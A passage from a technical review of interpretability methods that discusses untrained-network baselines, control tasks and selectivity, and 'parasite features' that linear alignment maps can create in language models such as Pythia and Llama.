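$$\frac{P(\text{high IIA} \mid \text{variable present})}{P(\text{high IIA} \mid \text{variable absent})}$$

The untrained network gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio's denominator. With the eight-layer map on Pythia, that estimate is close to 1, so a perfect score on the trained model barely changes the odds. The remedy is to try simpler maps until the search fails on the untrained network, then check whether it still succeeds on the trained one. The linear map meets that condition for the 410-million-parameter model.

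A large gap is better evidence, but it shows only that training made the search easier. Training also changes things other than the variable in question, such as which outputs the model prefers. A trained language model readily outputs names, or "yes" and "no", while an untrained LLaMA chooses among some 32,000 vocabulary items with no preference for the relevant two. Part of any gap will come from this difference. Training may also produce the information needed to compute the variable instead of the variable itself. In Geiger and colleagues' entailment experiment, the subspace that seemed to represent "the first word entails the second" turned out to hold the two words, so even a large gap there would not have shown that the subspace represented entailment.

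A negative gap means that training has made the activations harder for the map to use. This is informative for the first-object algorithm, because the distances between activations show that the equality network discards differences that don't affect its answer. It is much less informative for the small Pythia models, because crowded activations and poor optimization could each produce a negative gap. A negative gap doesn't prove that the variable is missing in either case, since a network could store it in a form that this class of maps handles badly.

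### Are fresh weights a fair comparison?

The likelihood ratio requires a network that lacks the variable but otherwise resembles the trained one. A randomly initialized network doesn't meet this requirement, because its activations have a different scale, different spacing between inputs and different dominant directions. Some of these differences help the search and others hinder it, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear. Standardizing each neuron's activation before it enters the map easily removes differences of scale and keeps the whole transformation invertible. The spacing and dominant directions are harder to match.

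One alternative is to shuffle the trained weights within each matrix. This preserves the distribution of the weights, including any unusually large ones, but destroys what training encoded in their arrangement. The arrangement also determines which inputs produce similar activations and which directions dominate, so a shuffled network would still have the wrong activation statistics.

Randomizing only the layers before the intervention, or only those after it, would be more informative than randomizing the whole network. If the earlier layers are random and the later ones are trained, a high IIA means the map can compute the variable from scrambled inputs. If the earlier layers are trained and the later ones are random, a high IIA means the map can steer the output even though the later layers never learned to use the variable.

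Early checkpoints have more realistic activations than a randomly initialized network, and a checkpoint from just before the model learns the task already produces sensible words. But the four-layer map's dip at step 1,000 would make the control look clean for a reason that probably has nothing to do with the variable. A model may also build part of a variable before its answers improve, in which case a high IIA at the checkpoint would be a correct detection. Fully trained models that never learn the task, such as the two smallest Pythias, avoid these timing problems but differ in size from the model under study.

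Transfer across seeds, which Wu and colleagues used, is weaker evidence than it appears. They took the drop to 0% on a second untrained LLaMA as a sign that the structure in the first had arisen by chance. But a map is specific to the coordinates of one network, and it can fail on another that has the same variable. Suppose we reorder the neurons of the pencil-and-paper equality network so that the two for the left pair trade places with the two for the right pair, and adjust the later weights to match. The network still computes the same function in the same way, but the swap that scored 100% now replaces right equality instead of left, and its score falls to 50%. For the test to be meaningful, one would also have to show that maps survive transfer between trained networks with different seeds.

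### What to report

A study that uses a trainable map should report the scores for making no intervention, always predicting the most common label, and using a random map, all on the same test pairs as the main result. The highest of these scores is the safest baseline for normalized IIA. The study should also report the raw scores so that readers can apply a different baseline.

A study should report the untrained network's IIA for every layer and every class of maps it tests, since both can change the result. The control also needs as much tuning as the main experiment. Loss on Pythia dropped late, so it is worth running the control well past its first plateau and publishing the loss curves. If the main result is the best of several seeds, the control result should be too, though showing every seed is better.

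Huang (2026), *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, provides a useful model for deciding whether a gap exceeds chance, although it studies a different kind of intervention. Huang switched off attention heads, the components that move information between word positions, in the small language model GPT-2. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half. The effect was 0.412 on a logarithmic scale, compared with an average of 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where $k$ is the number of the $B$ controls that match or beat the main result. None of the 1,000 random sets did, so the p-value is about 0.001.

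By the same formula, the smallest possible p-value with five untrained networks is 1/6, or about 0.17, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 networks. Huang's controls needed almost no extra computation because they reused existing effects, whereas each untrained network needs a newly trained map. That is still practical for small models, since all of Sutter and colleagues' Pythia experiments took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

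Huang also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, because accuracy near 100% can hide changes in confidence. The same measurement would help with Pythia, where trained and untrained models can both reach a perfect IIA. It needs no extra computation, since the search already computes the probability of the required output as its training loss. A difference in confidence would still need careful interpretation, because untrained output layers may give less extreme probabilities regardless of what the map has found.

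## Can the intervention also learn an arbitrary task?

The random-initialization control runs the search for the real task on an untrained network. A control task instead uses the trained network, with a task that nothing in its training would have led it to compute. If the search also succeeds on the control task, its success on the real task is weaker evidence about the network.

The idea comes from research on probes, which are classifiers trained on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe doesn't change the network's computation, so it can show that the activations contain some information but not that later layers use it. Still, probes raise the same doubt as alignment maps, because a flexible probe can learn which words are nouns even if the activations only identify each word.

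Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into 45 classes such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random class, so "table" might count as an adverb in every sentence. They drew the classes at roughly the frequencies of the real task, so that neither task had an easier mix of labels. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

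Each word has to keep the same random class in every sentence, because otherwise nothing a probe learned in training would help it on new sentences. A probe can do well only by identifying the word and remembering its class. The best possible score is therefore about the share of test words that also occur in the training data.

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

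| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Its small advantage in tagging could easily come from its greater ability to memorize. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removes much of that ability and barely lowers tagging accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it didn't help. Selectivity was 4.1 with dropout and 4.5 without it.

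### Scoring an intervention on word pairs

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted control tasks to interventions. Its benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks, each made of sentence pairs that differ in one feature. That feature determines which word should come next. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". The algorithm has one variable with two values, which in this example are singular and plural.

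All the methods they compare change the activation at one layer and one word position, along a single direction $a$ of length 1:

$$h' = h_b + \big((h_s - h_b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

This is an interchange intervention through a rotation that gives the variable one coordinate. The methods differ only in how they choose $a$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $a$ to make the source's word more probable. The linear probe method uses the direction a probe learns for telling the two classes of sentence apart, and the difference-in-means method subtracts one class's average activation from the other's. The last two methods don't use the model's outputs. Each method had 400 training examples per task and 100 separate test examples.

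Many words can follow these sentences, so Arora and colleagues didn't require the source's word to become the model's top choice. They measured how far the intervention shifts the balance between the two words. Write $y_b$ and $y_s$ for the words that fit the base and the source, $p$ for the model's ordinary probabilities and $p^*$ for its probabilities under the intervention. The log odds-ratio is

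$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^*(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^*(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.05 after the base sentence. With the intervention, "is" falls to 0.04 and "are" rises to 0.12. The ratio of "is" to "are" is 4 without the intervention, and the ratio of "are" to "is" is 3 with it, so the score is log(4 × 3), or about 2.5. A score of zero means the intervention did not change the balance between the two words, and a negative score means it shifted the balance towards the base's word.

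The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If all four numbers in the example were a million times smaller, the score would still be 2.5, although the model would almost never produce either word. This makes it possible to score a control task whose words don't fit the sentence at all.

### "Dog" and "give"

In the gender-agreement task, the correct next word is "he" after "John walked because" and "she" after "Jane walked because". The control task replaces "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give", and the controls for the other tasks use the same two words. Arora and colleagues took this design from Wu and colleagues' tests on the untrained LLaMA. DAS learns a new direction for the new words from the same sentences.

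For the real task, the score for a layer is the highest average log odds-ratio at any word position, and the overall score is the mean over layers. For selectivity, Arora and colleagues subtract the control score from the real score at each position and only then take the maximum. The order matters, as these invented figures for one layer show:

| Position | Real words | "Dog" and "give" | Difference |
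|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Preposition | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Last word | 3.5 | −1.0 | 4.5 |

The layer's real score is 9.0, from the subject, but its selectivity is 4.5, from the last word. Calculating selectivity from the two tasks' best scores would have given only 1.0. The two published numbers for a method can therefore describe different positions, so the selectivity may not apply to the position with the best real score.

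The results for the Pythia models, averaged over all 29 tasks, are:

| Parameters | Task accuracy | DAS, real task | Probe, real task | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.62 | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 31 million | 0.74 | 5.82 | 2.22 | 2.75 | 2.63 |
| 70 million | 0.77 | 7.60 | 2.70 | 2.87 | 2.86 |
| 160 million | 0.82 | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
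| 410 million | 0.86 | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 1 billion | 0.86 | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.88 | 9.58 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.88 | 8.88 | 3.72 | 2.57 | 4.15 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.89 | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

On the real tasks, DAS has a far larger effect than the probe in every model. On the 1-billion-parameter model, it scores 10.74 against the probe's 3.66. However, the probe is more selective in every model with at least 160 million parameters, scoring 4.24 against 3.34 on the 1-billion-parameter model. In the three largest models, DAS is also less selective than the difference in means. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

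The table also gives a minimum for how well DAS learned the control task. A layer's selectivity is at least as large as the gap between the real and control scores at the position where the real score peaks. The control score at that position must therefore be at least the real score minus the selectivity. This minimum averages 10.74 − 3.34 = 7.40 for the 1-billion model, so at the positions where DAS does best on the real words, it can typically shift the odds between "dog" and "give" by a factor of more than 1,600. Tuning for the control task may raise that figure, because Arora and colleagues chose the learning rate by DAS's score on the real tasks.

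A single direction is about the least flexible map one can train, and it still learned an arbitrary choice of output words. The problem also seems to grow with model size, since selectivity is 47% of DAS's real score in the smallest model and 25% in the largest. This may be partly because wider layers give the search more directions to choose from.

### How selectivity can exceed the real score

The probe's selectivity on the 1-billion-parameter model, 4.24, is higher than its score on the real task, 3.66. This can happen because selectivity is the real score minus the control score, and these scores are log odds-ratios, which can be negative. It could not happen with Hewitt and Liang's accuracies, which are never negative. Selectivity can exceed the real score in a layer only if the control score is negative at some position.

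DAS rarely has this problem because, unlike the probe, it trains on the control words. The probe learns to separate masculine from feminine subjects, or singular from plural ones, and relabelling doesn't change those classes. Its direction is therefore the same in both tasks, and its control score reflects only that direction's side effect on the odds of "dog" and "give". This effect can be positive or negative, and taking the maximum over positions favours those where it is negative.

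Some side effects are large. In one task, "What the young man did was" should be followed by "make", and "What the young man ate was" by "for". On the 1-billion model, the probe scores 5.59 on this task, but its selectivity is 11.38. This is probably because the verb "give" fits much better after "did was" than "dog" does. If the control task pairs "dog" with the sentences that need a verb, a successful swap will shift the odds in the wrong direction. This task and a longer version of it account for more than half of the net rise from 3.66 to 4.24.

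A simple fix is to run the control task a second time with "dog" and "give" swapped. For any fixed direction, the swap reverses the sign of the log odds-ratio, so the two control scores cancel. The probe's control score is then zero at every position, and its selectivity equals its real score. DAS, which trains anew for each version, could score well on both. This also shows that the comparison was uneven, because the control measures what DAS can learn but can't measure that for a method that doesn't train on outputs.

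High selectivity is not evidence that a direction isolates the variable from the rest of the activation. Arora and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation at a position with the source's, which involves no training and isolates nothing. On the 410-million-parameter model, this full swap has a selectivity of 4.45, higher than both the probe and DAS. It does well because the sentences in each pair differ in only one feature, so copying the whole activation copies that feature too.

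The full swap is more useful as a comparison for the real scores. On the 1-billion model it scores 4.23, while DAS scores 10.74 by moving the activation along one direction. DAS therefore makes the source's word much more likely, relative to the base's, than the source's own activation does. Merely copying the source's value would not easily explain this difference. In ordinary runs, differences along other directions may offset part of the effect, and a swap along one direction does not carry them over.

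A positive selectivity is not enough to accept a variable, as one task on the 14-million-parameter model shows. The model should prefer "ever" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" and "never" when the sentence begins with "The" instead. It gets this right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance, and the full swap scores just 0.10, so there is almost no sign that the model uses the feature. Yet DAS scores 5.50, and its selectivity, which subtracts the control, is still well above zero at 1.13.

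Arora and colleagues also followed two tasks through the training of the 1-billion-parameter model. DAS had an effect at every checkpoint, including the one before training. They didn't report selectivity for these checkpoints, but it would be worth measuring. For an untrained model, "any" and "some" are as arbitrary as "dog" and "give", so DAS should score about the same on the real task and the control task. Any remaining selectivity would come from noise and from taking the maximum over positions, and researchers could use it as a baseline for the trained model's selectivity.

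### What each kind of control task can catch

The "dog" and "give" control keeps the real grouping of the inputs, so sentences with plural subjects still belong together. A trained model probably already separates them from the singular ones, and the map only has to connect that distinction to two new words. The control therefore measures how freely the map can steer the output, not whether it memorizes inputs. Arora and colleagues note that they couldn't copy Hewitt and Liang's design exactly, because the correct output in their tasks depends on the types of the input words.

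In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a variable as having an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which determines what that value does. This distinction helps compare control tasks, which can replace either side with something arbitrary or join two real sides that we have no reason to expect the network to connect.

| Control task | Example | Input side | Output side | What success would reveal |
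|---|---|---|---|---|
| New output words | Singular subjects lead to "dog", plural ones to "give" | Real | Arbitrary | The map can steer outputs at will |
| Random grouping | A random half of the nouns lead to "is", the rest to "are" | Arbitrary | Real | The map can memorize inputs |
| Meaningless rule | The subject's gender decides between "is" and "are" | Real | Real, but unrelated | The map can connect separate features |

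A random grouping most closely resembles Hewitt and Liang's original task. It would detect a map that works like the lookup table in the proof of Sutter and colleagues' general theorem. The "dog" and "give" control could miss such a map, because success would look the same whether the map had memorized every noun or used a real singular–plural distinction.

Each noun has to stay in the same group throughout, and the test sentences have to reuse those nouns in new contexts. If researchers assigned each sentence to a group at random instead, even a map with unlimited memory would be at chance on new sentences, and the control score would be falsely reassuring. When a layer has more neurons than there are nouns, a linear function can usually assign any value to each noun, so almost any trainable map might learn the grouping. Researchers could increase the number of nouns until the control score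 falls, then check whether the real score stays high on the same nouns. Hewitt and Liang found a similar effect with probes. With fewer training sentences, part-of-speech accuracy fell less than control accuracy, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list.

The meaningless rule tests for parasite features. A map can pass this test without memorization or unusual words, because the network already separates the inputs by one feature and can already change the other in its output. Low scores on the other two controls wouldn't rule out this kind of false variable.

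All three examples involve properties that can be read off a single word. With hierarchical equality, the worry is that the map itself makes the comparison. A fairer control might use an equally difficult comparison that the network doesn't need, such as whether the first object matches the third instead of the second. A flexible map that starts from a complete description of the input should learn both comparisons equally easily. If the search does much better on the real comparison, the network's own computation is probably the reason. One would still have to check that the network hasn't discarded the details needed for the control, as the equality network nearly did with the first object.

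In any control of this kind, no map can change the network's answer when the base and source are the same input, so every map fails on those pairs if the control task requires a different answer. CausalGym avoids this by always drawing the base and source from different classes. Other studies can leave out identical pairs or lower the maximum score to account for them.

### Does the control score belong to the map?

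Subtracting the control score makes most sense if that score measures the map's own ability. Hewitt and Liang relied on this assumption for probes, reasoning that the representation can't contain random labels, so the probe must have learned them by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case that doesn't fit this assumption.

Their method uses no separate classifier. They freeze GPT-2, put a sequence of trainable vectors in front of the input, and let the model itself produce the label as its next word. For part-of-speech tagging they trained 200 such vectors. They compared this with two ordinary probes, on both the trained model and a randomly initialized copy:

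| Model | Method | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Trained prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | Multilayer probe | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear probe | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

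The two controls give opposite results for the prefix. It learns almost nothing on the random model, where always guessing the most common class would score 12.58%, so by that standard it is the most trustworthy of the three. But on the trained model it learns the control task best, which makes it the least selective.

Li and colleagues resolve the conflict by questioning the control task. If the prefix had learned the random labels by itself, it should also have learned them on the random model, but its accuracy there is only 7.66%. The two ordinary probes also do much worse on the control task when the model is random, so control accuracy depends on the representations as well as the probe. Li and colleagues suggest that the prefix redirects the model's internal computation to a new task, which is possible only if the model already has useful computation.

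Hewitt and Liang's results already suggested that control-task accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Linear probes reached 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's first layer and about 65% with its second. Hewitt and Liang thought the identity of each word might simply be easier to read from the first layer.

The objection applies even more strongly to interventions. A probe produces its own answer, but an intervention relies on the rest of the network to turn the altered activation into an answer. DAS can make "dog" and "give" depend on the subject's number only if the activation separates singular from plural subjects and the later layers respond when the activation is pushed towards either word. Training the network may well improve both. Part of the control score may also come from the real variable, because if the network represents number clearly, the map can use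 that representation to choose between the new words. In that case, subtracting the whole control score penalizes the network for having the variable.

Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the variable is absent. DAS's selectivity of 2.48 on the largest Pythia model could mean that the network represents grammatical features poorly, or that it represents them so clearly that a map can associate them with anything. The first explanation is hard to believe because this model has the highest task accuracy in the series.

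But the control still helps to estimate the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a high score when the variable is absent. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the map or the network supplied the ability. If DAS can easily make the subject's number control "dog" and "give", then making it control "is" and "are" is only modest evidence that the number controls those verbs in the network's ordinary runs. Li and colleagues' objection therefore undermines selectivity as a measure of the map's capacity, but not the use of control tasks to estimate false positives.

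The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends control-task baselines for all probing studies and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. The recommendation is sound, but for interventions, high selectivity doesn't justify that conclusion on its own. Reporting the real and control scores separately is safer, because a real score of 10 and a control score of 7 give the same difference as 3 and 0, even though the two cases are very different. Running both tasks on trained and untrained networks, as Li and colleagues did, also shows which part of a control score depends on training.

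A smaller concern is that the prefix has a selectivity of 5.48 on the random model in their table, despite having learned almost nothing. The most common class makes up 12.58% of the real labels but only 6.58% of the control labels, and this difference alone is enough to explain that selectivity.

### Aiming a control at a known shortcut

Recent control tasks often keep one shortcut intact and randomize everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had language models write out their reasoning before answering, then copied activations from that reasoning, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Some of these activations made the immediate answer correct, and Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to predict which ones would.

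A probe could rely only on an activation's position in the reasoning, since early activations work more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two control tasks to test for this. The first gave all the activations at a position the same random label, so a probe could succeed only by recognizing positions. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any link to the individual question.

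They scored the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen successful activation ranks above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real labels, 0.615 for random labels by position and 0.552 for the shuffled labels. The shuffled labels address the worry more directly, because they show how well a probe could do on the real task using position alone. The real probe beat the shuffled version for all 25 tasks on both models. Against random labels by position, one of the 50 probes had a selectivity of −0.021.

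The same approach could work for interventions. In hierarchical equality, a map might exploit a correlation between the required output and the ordinary outputs of the base and source. Researchers could shuffle the required outputs among all pairs that share the same two ordinary outputs, then train a new map. On unseen pairs, that map could do no better than give the most common answer for each combination of ordinary outputs. Its score would be a stricter baseline than the score from always giving the most common label overall.

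The choice of arbitrary labels can greatly change the result. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim et al., 2025) predicted properties of words from the input vectors of the language model BERT. One of its datasets contains people's ratings of how strongly 534 concepts relate to properties such as brightness or taste. The predicted ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real ones. Replacing the ratings with random numbers reduced the correlation to 0.01, but replacing each rating with the difference in length between the concept's name and the property's name gave a correlation of 0.71.

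The method would have seemed almost perfectly selective if random numbers had been the only control task, and hardly selective at all if word lengths had been, because random numbers have no pattern to learn while the length differences follow a simple one. A good control task should be about as regular as the real task, which is difficult to guarantee, so it makes sense to use several.

In a second dataset, which lists properties such as "is a bird", they gave each concept random categories, so that a raven might become a fruit and a building. A score that combines the precision and completeness of the top ten predictions fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The many other properties were unchanged, so averaging over all properties hid the drop on the random categories. The same problem can arise in an intervention study if most of its pairs require the same output under the real and control rules.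 The study should compare the two scores on the pairs where the rules require different outputs.

The measure of success matters too. Herasimchyk and colleagues also checked whether the predictions preserved each concept's ten nearest neighbours. On the ratings, this measure clearly separated the real task (0.56) from the word-length task (0.30). For interventions, the log odds-ratio and IIA can differ similarly. A direction may shift the odds between "dog" and "give" a thousandfold while both words remain extremely unlikely, which would produce a high log odds-ratio and an IIA of zero. A study that reports IIA for its real task should therefore report it for the control task as well.

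## Does restricting the map to linear functions solve the problem?

Most studies allow only linear maps, usually rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues wrote that the triviality problem "does not arise" under that restriction. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, keep to linear maps for a similar reason. They argue that a successful alignment shows less when the map is non-linear. In their method, the researcher specifies the answers a variable can produce and a rule for exchanging them, and the search fits a subspace to the network's own answer probabilities.

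The general theorem doesn't hold for linear maps. For instance, no linear map could make the four-input network appear to compute equality. But linear maps can still give false positives for particular algorithms. *Parasite Features*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, proves that linear maps, and even rotations, can pass the test with a variable that the network doesn't compute, and it finds such variables in trained language models.

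### A gender neuron that changes verbs

Sutter and colleagues start from two kinds of direction in activation space. A discriminative direction separates inputs, for example by giving high values to sentences with feminine subjects and low values to those with masculine subjects. Moving the activation along a steering direction changes the output, for example by making the next verb plural. A parasite feature is an apparent variable that a map creates by linking two such directions that the network doesn't connect.

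Their thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one neuron with no outgoing connections, whose value is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The enlarged model produces the same output as the original on every input, so the gender neuron does not affect which verbs the model chooses.

Let $g$ be the value of this neuron and $n$ the activation's position along the direction that controls verb number. Suppose a rotation has $(g+n)/\sqrt{2}$ as its first coordinate, which weights them equally. The base is "The man next to the counter" and the source is "The woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so suppose $n$ is the same in both runs and $g$ differs by 2.

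Swapping the coordinate raises it by $2/\sqrt{2}$. Rotating back splits this change equally between the two directions, so the gender neuron moves from −1 to 0, which has no effect, and $n$ rises by 1. If $n$ crosses the boundary between singular and plural, the model continues with "are" instead of "is". By the usual test, this would show that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb.

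Trained models don't need an artificial neuron for this, because a model that chooses correctly between "he" and "she" must already distinguish masculine from feminine subjects somewhere.

### When the two directions can be joined

Swapping one coordinate through any invertible linear map has a simple form:

$$h' = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

The intervention measures the difference between source and base along a reading direction $r$, then moves the base along a writing direction $w$. These directions are the same for a rotation but can differ for other linear maps, so $r$ can be the discriminative direction while $w$ has a large component along the steering direction. Sutter and colleagues construct this map in their proof.

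Let $\kappa$ be the distance the activation moves along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. If the source and base belong to different classes, the move must be long enough to change the output. If they belong to the same class, their small differences must not change it. The proof shows that both hold if

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\,\delta_{\text{disc}}} \;<\; \kappa \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

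Here one class lies above $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ on the discriminative direction and the other below $-\delta_{\text{disc}}$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference within a class. On the steering direction, the output takes one value when the activation is above $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ and the other when it is below $-\delta_{\text{steer}}$. $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}$ is the largest distance of any ordinary activation from zero, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance from a threshold. The theorem requires that the left-hand fraction be smaller than the right-hand one, so that a suitable $\kappa$ exists, and that the two directions not be parallel.

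This can easily happen, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose feminine subjects lie between 4.5 and 5.5 on the discriminative direction and masculine subjects lie between −5.5 and −4.5. The spread is then 1, and we can take $\delta_{\text{disc}} = 4$. Suppose also that all the sentences call for singular verbs and lie between −2 and −1.5 on the steering direction, where the thresholds are −1 and 1. The largest distance from zero is then 2 and the smallest gap is 0.5. The left-hand fraction is (2 + 1)/8 = 0.375 and the right-hand fraction is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so $\kappa = 0.4$ works.

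With that value, replacing a masculine subject's coordinate with a feminine subject's raises the activation by at least 9 × 0.4 = 3.6. Even an activation that starts at −2 reaches 1.6, which gives a plural verb. Swapping between two feminine subjects changes the activation by at most 0.4, so an activation of −1.5 rises to at most −1.1 and the verb stays singular.

The condition depends on how cleanly the classes separate relative to their spread, so the separation itself can be small. If we shrink all the gender differences tenfold, both fractions grow tenfold and $\kappa = 4$ still works, because the map amplifies the smaller differences. A rotation can't amplify them, and when the two directions are perpendicular, it passes on at most half of the difference. Sutter and colleagues' theorem for rotations therefore requires $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ itself to exceed $\varepsilon_{\text{max}}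 + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, along with a limit on the variation within each class. The shrunken example fails the first requirement, since $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ is 0.4 and $\varepsilon_{\text{max}} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$ is 3.

In the appendix proof for rotations, the published construction subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative direction, which pushes the output the wrong way under the paper's own definitions. Adding the two directions instead gives the stated result under the same conditions.

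The other qualification applies to both theorems. The proofs show that swaps within a class leave the network's output unchanged, but the result matches the algorithm only if the network's ordinary output already did. The nonsense algorithm gives a feminine subject a plural verb, whereas a competent model gives "The woman" a singular one, even after a swap between identical sentences. The theorems therefore cover a false explanation of something the network does correctly, such as addition, but not all of the gender algorithm.

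### Nonsense agreement and carrying the one

The experiments use a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention then swaps the first coordinate. In the version that Sutter and colleagues trained, the linear map stretches the plane of those two coordinates along two perpendicular axes, which adds only an angle and two stretch factors to the rotation's parameters.

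For swaps of one coordinate, a rotation followed by a two-dimensional linear map can do anything that an arbitrary invertible linear map can do. Such a swap depends only on the directions $r$ and $w$, and any two directions lie in a common plane.

In the first task, the subject's gender has to determine the verb's number in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 400 sentence pairs and tested it on 50 others. They intervened on the residual stream, the running total that every transformer layer reads from and adds to, at the subject's last token. For pairs with the same gender, the training target was no change, which avoids the impossible cases. They measured success with CausalGym's log odds-ratio. The more flexible map had a strong effect across layers, and the rotation had a weaker but clear effect.

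Sutter and colleagues repeated the task on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer scored 2.83 with the more flexible map and 2.03 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, the scores were 2.46 and 2.53, so a rotation could make a subject's gender shift the odds between singular and plural verbs by a factor of about 12. They leave open why the two maps did equally well there, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rotations are safe.

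No researcher would propose that English verbs agree with gender, so this false variable is unlikely to mislead anyone. The second task is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A benchmark of interpretability methods includes the hypothesis that the model computes a carry-one variable, which is true when the last digits add up to more than 9. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

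Rotations fail to find the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible map controls the answer well. Sutter and colleagues trained this map on 34,400 pairs and tested it on 1,000 others, intervening at the last token of the prompt. From these results alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the carry exists in a form that rotations are too rigid to capture.

### How to recognize a parasite

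Sutter and colleagues then repeated the search for each number from 1 to 9, requiring a change in the carry to change the answer by that number instead of by 10. The map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. This is a control task with a meaningless rule, since a carry never changes a sum by 7, for example. Because the map learned all nine rules so easily, its success with 10 provides little evidence that the network has a carry variable, although the network may still have one.

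A map of the two-dimensional plane gives more direct evidence. Sutter and colleagues moved test prompts to points spread evenly over the plane and recorded how the output changed. In the addition task, problems with and without a carry form two clusters along one diagonal. The regions where the answer rises or falls by 10 lie along the other diagonal. Both clusters lie between these regions, where the answer doesn't change. The nonsense agreement task has the same layout.

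For comparison, the same kind of map was trained on real subject-verb number agreement. In that task, singular prompts lie in the region that produces singular verbs and plural prompts lie in the region that produces plural verbs, so the direction that separates the inputs can also steer the output.

The difference suggests a test that takes less work: swap both coordinates instead of one. For a real variable, this should move the base to where the source lies and change the output accordingly. With a parasite, the base should move from one cluster to the other but stay within the region where the output doesn't change, so swapping both coordinates would have less effect than swapping one, even though it copies more of the source's activation.

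Both tests examine what happens when researchers alter the plane. They also need to know whether the network uses it in ordinary runs, so Sutter and colleagues deleted it, by setting the activation's component in the plane to zero at layer 20, and measured accuracy on ordinary addition:

| What they removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The plane found for the carry-one variable | 98.8% |
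| Random planes, average of ten | 99.12% (± 0.13) |

The loss is about three extra errors per thousand. This is slightly more than the variation among random planes would suggest, so the plane may not be entirely irrelevant. But if the last digits are random, 45% of additions involve a carry, and a network that never carried would get only about 55% right. So the plane is almost unnecessary for computing the answer, even though it is sufficient to control it.

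Later parts of a language model can compensate when an earlier part is deleted, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, so a small drop in accuracy after deleting the plane doesn't prove that the network never uses it. The network might also hold a second copy of the carry elsewhere, or earlier layers might already have used the carry. Researchers can check the deletion test by deleting a direction they accept as real, such as the one for grammatical number, and seeing whether accuracy falls. They can't run a deletion test on the nonsense agreement task, because the model doesn't perform that task.

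Sutter and colleagues reject the claim that this particular map found the carry variable. They note that the variable could still exist in a non-linear form, so the results don't show that Llama adds without carrying.

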